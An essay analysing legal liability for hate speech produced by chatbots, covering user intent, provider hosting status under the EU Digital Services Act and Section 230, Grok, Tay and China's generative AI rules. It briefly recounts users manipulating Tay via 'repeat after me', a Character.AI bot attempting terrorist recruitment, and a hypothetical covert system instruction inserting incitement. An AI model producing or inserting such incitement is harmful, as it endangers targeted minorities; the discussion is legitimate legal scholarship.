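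Conclusions about abusive images do not transfer easily to hate speech. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is generally a crime in itself, so a prosecutor does not need a theory about who is "speaking" through the image, whereas the identity of the speaker can decide a hate speech case. In both kinds of case, though, holding users responsible requires finding them, and the provider has the records. In another suit described by Techdirt, a woman alleges that xAI did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and the IP address that would have helped identify her stepfather.

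### Terms of service

xAI also wants the man to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue the company. For this it relies on a clause in its terms under which users indemnify xAI, meaning that they pay its damages and legal costs, for claims related to "your User Content or Outputs". Techdirt quotes the clause. The wording puts what the model generates next to what the user typed, and makes the user pay for both.

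A contract such as xAI's terms can divide costs between the parties who agreed to it, but neither the state nor the minority attacked in a leaflet has agreed to those terms. Criminal guilt depends on the statute and on what the accused did and knew, so a user cannot take over a company's guilt by accepting its terms. Courts also commonly refuse to enforce promises to cover the costs of another party's deliberate crime.

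Users may even dispute that they agreed to the terms at all. The Californian broadcaster KQED reports that xAI argued three people suing it had accepted updated terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen.

Terms can still serve as evidence in a criminal trial. A clear ban on hateful content may help show that a user knew the request was forbidden, or that the provider did not want such texts. But the ban is weak evidence of the provider's attitude if the company knew that its chatbot routinely produced such content anyway. Terms also give a provider little protection against the German doctrine of adoption, since the Hamburg and Munich courts looked at how a text appeared to its readers. Someone who comes across a post by Grok does not see what another user agreed to.

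### The innocent agent

If someone brings about an offence through a person who bears no guilt, an "innocent agent", criminal law treats the first person as the perpetrator. In an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and put the bottle aside, but the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to give the poison.

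The German Criminal Code also treats anyone who commits an offence "through another" as a perpetrator. "Another" means another human being, and English cases on innocent agents typically involve people too. A lawyer may therefore prefer to say that someone who uses a machine commits the offence directly. This makes little practical difference, because either way a user with the required state of mind cannot escape conviction by pointing out that the model had none.

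Suppose someone gives a tourist a placard calling for a minority's expulsion, written in a language the tourist cannot read, and sends him through town with it. The person who supplied the placard is the offender, and the tourist is innocent. A chatbot cannot be guilty either, but it writes much of the message itself.

The doctrine still applies here as long as the text does what the user intended. A user who wants residents to drive out a minority does not have to foresee each sentence that argues for it, just as the mother in 1840 did not have to foresee the involvement of the nurse's son. But the doctrine does not make anyone guilty of a result they never wanted. The user's mental element must be established separately, as must publicity where the offence requires it.

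The doctrine of innocent agency does not always point to the user. Suppose an employee of the provider secretly instructs the model to insert incitement against the minority into texts about the town. A user asks for a local history, does not notice the insertion and gives copies to the neighbours. Here the employee has the guilty purpose, and the user is the innocent agent.

### A test by degree of control

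These examples suggest a test that asks how much of what makes the text punishable came from the request and how much the model added. The number of words matters little, because a single line can fix the group, the accusation and the demand, leaving the model to fill in a page of phrasing. Documents that the user pastes in count towards the user's share, while the system prompt counts towards the provider's. The test fits the ruling in *GEMA v OpenAI*, where the court treated simple prompts as a reason to hold the provider responsible.

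Reading the request alongside the reply is often enough to judge how much the user's instructions contributed to the hateful passage. If doubt remains, an expert could run the request many times on the same model with the same settings, both with and without the hostile instructions. The share of replies that contain the passage with those instructions, minus the share without them, estimates how much the instructions contributed.

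If the passage appears in 95 of 100 replies to the original request but in 1 of 100 replies to the cleaned version, the user effectively ordered it. If the counts are 60 and 58, it came mainly from the model or the provider's instructions. If they are 2 and 1, the passage was mostly due to chance, unless the user generated a hundred replies and kept one of the two hateful ones. That user controlled the result by selecting it, much as an editor does. The persistent rephrasing that xAI alleges would also count as control.

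The experiment requires the original model, system prompt and settings. The provider may have changed or deleted these, and has an interest in presenting them favourably. The result is also a degree of control, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit. The court would still need to decide how much control is enough, and it should do so separately for each passage on which the charge depends.

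In case B, the user's request specified the target and the demand, so the user is the author of the call to drive out the minority even if the model wrote every sentence. Suppose the model also invented an accusation, not specified in the request, that members of the minority kidnap children. A user who reads the leaflet before handing it out adopts that accusation too. If the user never read the leaflet, they are still the author of the call, but the accusation is much harder to attribute to them.

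In case D, the request for a town history determined none of the hateful content, so the user is not its author. The doctrine of the innocent agent does not apply either, because the user had no guilty purpose. If the user notices the passage and distributes the text anyway, the user is from then on in much the same position as in case B.

Many real requests will fall between the two. A user might ask for "an honest account of the trouble this minority has caused", and the model might end its account with a call for expulsion. The user chose the target and the hostile slant but did not ask for the call. A propagandist could exploit this by only hinting. If the same prompt, run repeatedly, nearly always produced the call, that would help to expose the trick, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the user knew it would.

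A clear result in the user's favour does not make the provider the author. The call in case D may have come from patterns in the training data and chance in sampling, without anyone at the company choosing it either.

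## The view that no one speaks

If neither the user nor the provider chose the call in case D, perhaps nobody made it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes similar reasoning about authorship at the US Copyright Office. On that reasoning, a person is more of an author the more predictably the output follows from their choices, and an output has no human author if the system produced it by recombining material unpredictably.

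People who say that generated text has no speaker may be claiming that the text expresses nothing, because no one meant anything by it. Or they may be claiming that no court could hold anyone responsible for the text, even if it is meaningful. Either claim can be true without the other. A four-year-old who shouts a racial slur at a neighbour utters a meaningful insult, but no court can convict the child. Someone who drowns out a religious service with a siren is responsible for the disturbance, although the siren expresses nothing.

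### Words that nobody meant

The American law professor Dan Burk argues in *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024) that a chatbot's output expresses nothing because no one means anything by it. Asemic writing looks like writing but has no content, like a page of invented letters. According to the discussion notes *AI and Defamation*, Burk concludes that chatbot output is not meaningful enough to defame anyone. If he is right, the same output can hardly incite hatred either.

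His claim fits a well-known description of language models. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors wrote that such a model stitches word sequences together based on how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Does AI Have Speech Rights* quotes their conclusion that the output "is not grounded in communicative intent". On their account, a model that produces the words "drive them out" is not trying to say anything.

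Philosophers compare generated text with accidental writing. Williams and Bayne (2024) write in *Chatting with Bots* that ants that happened to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would assert nothing, because they did not intend to produce speech. If the ants spelled out a call to drive out a minority, the town would erase it but would have no one to prosecute.

A chatbot's leaflet is not an accident in the way that a sentence traced by ants would be. Ants almost never trace a sentence, but a model without safeguards will write a leaflet against a minority nearly every time someone asks for one. The model can do this because its training data includes similar texts by people who meant what they said.

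The words also keep their ordinary meaning. Philosophers of language distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. "It's cold in here" is a sentence about temperature whoever says it, but a guest may use it to mean that the host should shut the window. Burk's argument is plausible for speaker's meaning, since perhaps nobody used the leaflet's words to convey anything. It is much weaker for sentence meaning, because anyone who knows the language can read the leaflet, translate it and work out whom it threatens.

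At the other extreme, the American scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover defend "intentionless free speech" for machines, borrowing from literary theory the idea that readers, not authors' intentions, bring a text into existence. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* rejects this idea. Lawyers may not have to take sides. Grimmelmann argues in *The Defamation Machine* that they need not accept philosophers' answers, because they already treat corporations as human enough to commit defamation. This comparison helps only partly, because a chatbot's reply, unlike most corporate press releases, has no employee behind it who meant what it says.

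### Asserting, insulting and inciting

Speech act theory, which goes back to the British philosopher J. L. Austin, is the study of what people do by saying something. It distinguishes the words (the locution) from the act a speaker performs with them, such as stating or ordering (the illocution), and from the effects on the world (the perlocution). In the leaflet, the sentence "Drive them out" is the locution and the call to the residents is the illocution. If a family then lives in fear of an attack, that fear is a perlocutionary effect.

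This matters because hate speech laws often name illocutions, such as inciting or insulting. Denying a genocide is an assertion.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Microsoft researchers Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) treat chatbot outputs as speech acts to measure how they harm social groups. They define a demeaning act as one that disempowers a group by stressing its difference from others. Their example, from a collection of machine-generated sentences, is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up". They treat demeaning as something the system does and the harm as its effect. In their view, part of that effect, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, occurs as soon as the system generates the text. The scheme is useful for sorting outputs, but a court can't use it to decide who insulted whom. They tie illocution, the act performed in saying something,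 to purpose, and one can sort sentences by the purpose their wording suggests without showing that anyone had that purpose.

Williams and Bayne ask whether a chatbot can assert anything. They find a good deal to suggest that it can. Developers tune chatbots to give true information, and a chatbot will often defend a claim when challenged or retract it when shown to be wrong. But most theories of assertion require mental states. On Paul Grice's account, a speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of this recognition. It is doubtful that a chatbot has such intentions.

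Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose work Williams and Bayne discuss, add that anything that makes assertions must be open to sanction, meaning that losing credibility must be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints change its readings but can't harm it, because it has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that chatbots are different.

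Williams and Bayne place chatbot output in a middle category, "proto-assertion". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day does something like asserting without yet having all the abilities that assertion requires, and they think chatbots are also partway to asserting. Some of their evidence, such as studies of how poorly models reasoned about other people's beliefs, concerns models that developers have since replaced. Even if the category is right, it is awkward for a criminal court, which cannot convict anyone for something that only partly counts as a statement.

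Even a chatbot that could assert facts, such as a town's population, might be unable to incite anyone. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that assertion and apology are different acts, and that a chatbot writes "I" only because its training text is full of people writing about themselves. Insulting and inciting also differ from assertion, because a person who disparages a minority expresses contempt for it, and a person who calls for its expulsion normally wants it gone.

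### What readers make of the text

Readers can understand the leaflet, and be frightened by it, without answering any of these questions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) uses the term "quasi-assertion" for cases in which the full intentions are missing but the reader may still gain information. Hate speech laws also mostly focus on the reader. German courts ask how a reasonable and unbiased audience would understand the words, and in Britain a text's likely effect can be enough.

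A resident who finds the case B leaflet in the letterbox cannot tell whether a neighbour or a model wrote it. The resident has as much reason to be afraid either way, because somebody delivered it door to door.

Knowing that a machine wrote a text can still change how people read it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a user named Riehl that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. On 19 May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI. One of her three reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that ChatGPT was communicating actual facts. This reason depended on what such a reader could conclude from the text, and she did not hold that generated text has no meaning.

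Other readers may well react differently. Tedone (2026) writes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the more people trust chatbots, the more likely they are to take the output as accurate despite any disclaimers. The Hamburg court had already assumed that users give Grok's posts particular weight. A call to drive out a minority may sway readers who don't trust the chatbot, since it can appeal to hatred they already feel.

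Burk's argument therefore has little effect in German law. It may show that the personal statement section 130(1) requires is missing when the model generates the words. But a user who hands out the leaflet as a personal appeal makes that statement, and section 130(2) does not require one.

### A statement with no one to charge

The claim about responsibility causes prosecutors more trouble. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, posed as an ordinary member of the public to try several chatbots on the website character.ai. One of them, presented as a senior leader of the Islamic State group, tried to recruit him. Hall wrote in 2024 that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it was hard to identify a person who could be legally responsible for a chatbot's statements. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed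 to combat AI chatbots* reports that he also found that the site's terms prohibited users from submitting terrorist content but did not mention content the bots generated. The company replied that its terms forbade hate speech and extremism.

Hall's diagnosis covers two different situations. In the first, someone may have set up the Islamic State character to recruit people, but the police may be unable to find that person behind an anonymous account. In the second, the police may find everyone involved, but none of them had the required state of mind. A propagandist will try to make the first situation look like the second. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, warns that mass-produced text can erode accountability and obscure who wrote or intended it.

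In 2025 Hall doubted that anyone at the developer could be liable, because prompts influence the text so heavily. He told Index on Censorship that it is "very hard to see" how an engineer or data scientist upstream could be responsible for it (*The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible*, 2025). That July, in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), he called chatbot radicalisation the most difficult problem that generative AI raises for terrorism law, and suggested considering a new offence based on race hatred.

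His diagnosis needs some adjustment for hate speech. In Britain a company can be the defendant, although prosecutors will usually still need to identify a senior person whose state of mind counts as the company's. His point about prompts also fits case B better than case D, where the prompt was harmless.

Treating the chatbot itself as the responsible party has not worked. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and lost in 2024. According to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, AI systems are legally objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter. Objects cannot be guilty, so when one causes harm, the law either traces the harm to a person, such as a manufacturer or the owner of an animal, or treats it as an act of God. Some scholars see a "responsibility gap" with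 AI, meaning that the law no longer assigns responsibility the way people think it should.

Writers on both sides compare chatbots to children. The philosopher Philip Nickel describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. Salib (2024), an American legal scholar, argues that an output doesn't express its creator's thoughts, just as a child's speech doesn't express her parents'. Both comparisons are sound, but they fit different texts. A model that writes a leaflet around the user's target and demand carries the user's message, much as the daughter carries her father's. Case D is more like a child chatting at school, who carries nobody's message, and Nickel himself allows that responsibility for artificial speech may lie "with nobody at all".

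### Free speech without a speaker

If nobody speaks, the state can arguably ban the text without restricting anyone's freedom of speech. In July 2025, after Grok had offended Polish politicians including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." Salib makes a legal version of the argument for the United States. He writes that there is no protected speech without a communication from a protected speaker, though outputs may have some First Amendment protection in other ways. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) argues only that the First Amendment does not protect every output of large general-purpose models.

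The claim that no one speaks can make a company easier to sue. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project sued Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, argues that a chatbot's output is words but not speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* starts from this tension. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the case settled without a definitive answer.

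In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) concedes that a speaker may be practically impossible to identify, but he denies that this decides the matter. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the right to receive information. In *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed law professors to challenge Turkey's blocking of YouTube, although the blocking order was not aimed at them. Bassini quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who writes that censoring a political novel written by an algorithm is as problematic for a reader as censoring one written by Tolstoy. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the American advocacy group TechFreedom, also starts from the listener. According to *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026), Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones hold that the legal threshold is whether there is speech, not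 whether there is a speaker.

Bassini distinguishes coverage from protection, so his argument has less bearing on liability than it may seem to. If freedom of expression covers a text, the state has to justify restricting it, but the restriction may still be lawful. Legislators can therefore forbid a chatbot to produce defamation or other illegal content. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, who firmly rejects human rights for AI, likewise argues in Index on Censorship that even if AI had freedom of expression, European law would not protect hate speech.

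Readers' rights limit how far a government can rely on Gawkowski's remark. Although Grok has no freedom of speech that Poland could violate, a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the prime minister would restrict what Poles can read, and the government would have to justify it.

Bassini fears that making providers directly liable for every illegal output would discourage small companies from entering the market while the systems still make many mistakes. He would prefer to require providers to act once somebody has reported the content. He argues that providers, like hosts, neither know nor control what the system writes, though he admits that the output is "something more like their own product". His article leaves out the role of users, which matters a great deal when the user asked for hate speech.

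### Liability without a speaker

Courts can often hold someone liable without finding a speaker. German civil courts can order a direct interferer to stop whether or not anyone meant the words. In the United States, Nina Brown proposes treating defamatory output as a product defect. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, she thinks developers will almost never have the intent that defamation law requires, and asks instead what they should do to reduce a known risk. Her approach would be less useful against hate speech, because product liability compensates people for their own injuries, and a leaflet against a whole minority may cause no individual an injury that a court can measure in money.

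Criminal law offers fewer alternatives, and they depend on what a person did with the text, such as handing it out in case B or knowingly letting the account keep posting in case C. If the user in case D never noticed the passage and the provider had tried to prevent such output, probably no one has committed an offence. Similarly, if a misprint turned a harmless headline into a slur, the newspaper would have to withdraw the page, but no one would have committed incitement.

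## The view that the provider is only a host

A provider can argue that somebody else is the speaker and that it only hosts the text, comparing itself to Facebook, which stored Tahra Ahmed's posts but did not write them. If that comparison holds, the provider normally has to act only after somebody reports a text. The comparison depends on whether the text came from somebody other than the provider.

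### Why hosts get special treatment

A host does not choose what its users write and cannot read all of it. Full liability would also push it to delete lawful posts. Suppose a post earns the host one cent and an illegal post costs it €1,000. The host would then lose money, on average, by keeping any post with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being illegal. Most of the posts it deleted would be lawful, and their authors would bear the loss. Even if the host is exempt, the user who wrote an illegal post is still liable for it.

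These reasons apply only partly to generated text. Like a social network, a chatbot provider doesn't pick the individual sentences, and its staff could not read millions of replies. But the provider can change how its model writes, which a social network cannot do with its users.

The worry about excessive deletion also applies to chatbot providers. A provider with full liability would probably refuse more requests, including some from historians and content moderators with good reasons for asking. But unlike a host, it can have the model write a different reply, such as one that explains a propaganda leaflet without producing a new one. A refusal also doesn't delete anything the user has already said.

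The argument that there is someone else to pursue holds in case B, where the user ordered the leaflet and handed it out, but not in case D, where the user asked for a town history and contributed nothing hateful.

### Hosting under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act took its protection for hosts from a 2000 directive. The Act defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", according to the reprint in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*. A recipient is anyone who uses the service.

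Under Article 6, a host is not liable for such information as long as it does not actually know that it is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps the protection only if it promptly removes the content or blocks access to it. A host facing a claim for damages also loses the protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. *Layer two*, a guide by the law firm Allen & Overy, explains that a sufficiently clear notice counts as actual knowledge, but only of the specific item reported. Courts can still order a host to end or prevent an infringement, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store, as Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* shows.

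The exemption covers criminal as well as civil liability, so it matters for hate speech. But a provider that falls outside it is not automatically guilty.

The dispute is about the words "provided by". A provider can argue that the user supplies the information by making the request. Without the request the text would not exist, and a detailed request determines most of its content. The software then processes the request automatically, without the knowledge of anyone at the company.

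The wording of the definition counts against this argument because it requires that the recipient both provide the information and request its storage. If asking for a text counted as providing it, the first condition would add very little. In ordinary language, too, asking for something is different from providing it. According to the Act's introductory recitals, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service itself.

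An older judgment, *Google France* (2010), supports the same conclusion. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether Google was a host for the advertisements that companies placed next to its search results. The court asked whether Google's role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, and said that any part Google played in drafting the advertising message was relevant. A chatbot's provider supplies a system whose main purpose is drafting text. The process is automatic, but it is hard to call it passive when the system writes a page in response to a one-line prompt.

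The Government of the Netherlands' *Study on redefining 'hosting' under article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive* (2020) proposed a definition of hosting that would exclude most generated text more clearly. It would define hosting as the storage of content by third parties who are not the host, for audiences that those third parties select. A user may select the audience for a leaflet, but asking a chatbot to write it does not by itself make the text the user's content.

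The argument for host status is stronger when the user supplies more of the content. If a user dictates the accusations, the demand and the order of the arguments, much of the information comes from a recipient of the service. The DSA has no rule for dividing a single text between user and model, so a court would have to decide whether the illegal part came from the request or from the model.

### A chat window and a search engine

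In a standalone chatbot, the user types into a private window and the model generates a reply without retrieving other people's web pages. The provider may store the conversation so that the user can return to it. Storing the user's messages looks like hosting, but the provider's system generated the replies.

The provider would also seldom be notified of hateful replies, and a host keeps its protection until it knows about the content. In case A only the user sees the leaflet, and someone who ordered a hateful leaflet is unlikely to report it. Host status would therefore protect the provider against liability for nearly all private replies.

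The provider of a chatbot inside a search engine has a somewhat better claim to be only a host. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe how such a system retrieves web documents that match the query, adds them to the prompt and has the model answer from them. If the answer quotes a hateful page word for word and links to it, the provider's role is close to that of an ordinary search engine. The comparison fails when the model adds an accusation that none of the pages contain. The Munich court denied Google a host's protection for its AI Overviews for this kind of reason.

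On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. This category is for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These include assessing and reducing the risk that its service spreads illegal content.

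Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission considered ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts "including by searching the web". On the same day, the Commission classified Reddit and Roblox, but not ChatGPT, as very large online platforms. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* attributes the difference to the fact that Reddit and Roblox let users spread third-party content to the public.

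OpenAI could still try to use the decision in its defence. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, and the only intermediary services it lists are transmission, temporary storage (caching) and hosting. ChatGPT's search function is therefore presumably one of these. But a company can be an intermediary for some information and the source of other information, like a newspaper that hosts readers' comments below its own articles. So the classification doesn't settle who is liable for a sentence the model composed.

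It is also unclear how far the classification reaches. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that only some of ChatGPT's users use search and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of the search function. On that reading, OpenAI would have to examine how readily ChatGPT writes hateful leaflets, even if it is not liable for any particular leaflet.

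### Grok on X

When a chatbot posts on a social network, the network and the chatbot's provider can have different roles. If a company unrelated to X ran a chatbot through an X account, X would host the chatbot's posts, and the company would be the recipient of X's service who provided them. The company could not call itself a host merely because X is one.

Grok does not fit this pattern, because the provider of X also developed Grok, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes. Under Article 6(2) of the DSA, a host loses its protection if the recipient of its service acts under the host's authority or control. Even if Grok's account is treated as an ordinary account on X, the same company runs both the account and the network. In case C, X therefore has a weak claim to be the host of the leaflet, though it hosts the post in which the user requested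 it.

Poland complained to the Commission in July 2025 about Grok's insults against its politicians. Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) reported the plan on 9 July. Gawkowski, the Polish digital affairs minister, warned that Poland could ban X and, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*, spoke of "a new level of hate speech that is being directed by algorithms". He then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. According to Tar's *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* (2025), the letter alleged a breach of the DSA and pointed to systemic risks to fundamental rights.

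IT-Online reports that the European Commission sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, including questions about antisemitic content from mid-2025. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok.

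Hate speech plays a smaller part in these proceedings than the Polish complaint might suggest. The announcement's only examples of illegal content are manipulated sexual images. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier did mention antisemitic content when he explained the case, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. Do Rzeczy's *Miliony seksualizowanych obrazów". Wicepremier uderza w Muska* quotes a post in which Gawkowski said the Commission had acted at Poland's request, but the announcement does not mention Poland.

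The case was still undecided in December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) described it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* as a test of whether the EU can enforce the Act. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She concluded that the reports should have covered Grok, which comes in three variants, because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. The Commission can order interim measures, accept commitments from X or find that X broke the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*.

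None of these steps would require the Commission to decide whose speech Grok's posts are. Showing that it is a host would not help X either, because these duties apply to very large platforms, which are hosts by definition.

### Section 230 in the United States

American law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The protection continues even after a service is notified of allegedly unlawful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court reasoned that liability after notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about.

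The protection depends on the word "another". The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A text can have more than one content provider, so a chatbot company is not protected merely because the user contributed to it. Courts have asked whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. For case B, the company would have to argue that everything unlawful about the leaflet came from the user's request.

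Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that whether a company has a host's immunity depends on how it builds its system. A model that composes new text is unlikely to have immunity in many cases. A system that only quotes existing pages has a better chance, since an appeals court protected Google's automatic search snippets in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. But even an exact quotation can mislead. In their example, a system asked what to do during a seizure answered with a medical website's list of things not to do. The system's selection made the website's words dangerous. Systems that retrieve several pages and paraphrase them fall in between, because they can add claims that appear on none of the pages.

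They also point out that legal risk may discourage companies from using the safer training method. If a company has contractors write example answers to make its chatbot safer, the output looks more like the company's own speech. If it relies on ratings from ordinary users, it has a better claim to immunity, but users can manipulate the model. Companies use the contractors' answers to teach models to refuse hateful requests.

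But a company that only offers somebody else's model probably has immunity, according to Henderson and colleagues, because the model's developer may count as the other content provider. The Hamm court reached nearly the opposite result for the German clinic, which could not shift responsibility to the firm that had built its chatbot.

Some court decisions since then have gone against technology companies. Henderson and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania court that dismissed a claim against TikTok over a child's death in a "Blackout Challenge". In 2024 a federal appeals court revived much of that case and held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendations were the company's own expression. If choosing which videos to show can be a company's own speech, new sentences composed by its chatbot are even harder to attribute to others.

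The two American chatbot rulings of May 2025 did not decide whether a chatbot's output is information from another content provider or the company's own speech. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* decided the case under defamation law, and Judge Conway's decision on Character.AI concerned the First Amendment and product liability. A year later, the law firm Morrison Foerster was still asking the question.

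Whether the provider is only a host matters little for hate speech in the United States. Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, but most hateful content creates no liability anyway, because the First Amendment protects it. Henderson and colleagues make a similar point about hate speech that researchers get models to produce in safety tests. Some hateful text is criminal, such as a true threat, but Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. The provider's status could matter if the leaflet falsely accused a named resident of kidnapping, but the resident would then be suing for defamation, not hate speech.

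### Text that the user supplied

The argument that the provider is only a host is strongest when the user supplies the hateful text and the model merely repeats it. If someone pastes in a finished leaflet and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, everything that makes the leaflet illegal was there before the model processed it, so the information plainly came from the user. Henderson and colleagues compare a model that reuses material from the prompt to a platform that copies what its users provide, and add that the extent of the copying may affect immunity.

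Translation is less clear-cut. The model chooses every word of the translated leaflet, but a faithful translation takes its target, accusations and demand from the original. There is therefore a good argument that an accurate translation is the user's information, at least if a court looks at content rather than wording. That argument fails if the translation adds to the hatred. If the original says that the minority "should think about leaving" and the model writes "drive them out", the call to violence came from the model. A court could check this by comparing the two texts, which is much easier than working out how much a short request contributed to a new leaflet.

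Even exact repetition is harder to defend as hosting when it happens in public. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with its own Twitter account, and users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, some of them by telling it to "repeat after me". Users supplied the repeated words, but Microsoft had built the function that posted them to its own account. Twitter hosted the posts. Microsoft could claim the same role only for the words users had dictated, and readers often could not tell which those were.

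## The view that the law should bind the provider whoever speaks

On this view, the law should name the company that offers the chatbot and state what it has to prevent, without deciding who the speaker is. A legislator could have required Microsoft to keep Tay from posting racist messages without deciding whether the speaker was Microsoft, Twitter or the users who dictated the words. Much safety law works this way. A factory owner has to put a guard on a machine regardless of who might reach into it. The EU's Digital Services Act likewise requires very large services to assess and reduce risks, whoever wrote the content.

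The approach is most attractive in case D, where neither the user nor the provider wanted the call to drive out the minority, because a duty to prevent such passages can apply even if nobody meant them. How well the approach works depends on what the duty covers. China forbids the content itself, Britain requires care about content that would be criminal, and one British proposal would forbid programs built to produce it.

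### China's ban on content

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 forbids content that promotes ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. It also requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". They must also take effective measures against discrimination, for example on grounds of ethnicity, belief or sex, when selecting training data and designing algorithms.

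The ban does not depend on anyone's intention or on publication, so it covers the private leaflet in case A, the public post in case C, and the passage in case D that nobody requested.

The Chinese rules still take some account of the speaker. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content, a category that Chinese internet law already used for people and organisations that create posts. The authorities thus used regulation to settle a question on which the Munich and Berlin courts disagreed. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem (for instance, by further training), and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who use the service for illegal activities, for example by restricting or closing their accounts.

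In early 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these rules into tests in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document is not a statute, but under it providers are to assess themselves against its requirements when they register a service with the authorities. It lists 31 risks, and 17 of these, including ethnic hatred and several forms of discrimination, determine which questions a model should refuse. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

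| What the 2024 document tests | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the generated content is acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

These thresholds are more lenient than the wording of Article 4. A model passes the refusal test if it refuses at least 285 of 300 sampled questions. If users send 10,000 requests like those in the test, a model at the threshold answers about 500 of them. Because the questions are only a sample, a model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% has about a 57% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 90% has a chance well below 1%.

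Because a chatbot draws its words at random, testing how often it fails suits it better than requiring it never to fail. But Article 4 makes no exception for rare failures, so a provider that passes the test may still be in breach when its chatbot writes a hateful leaflet.

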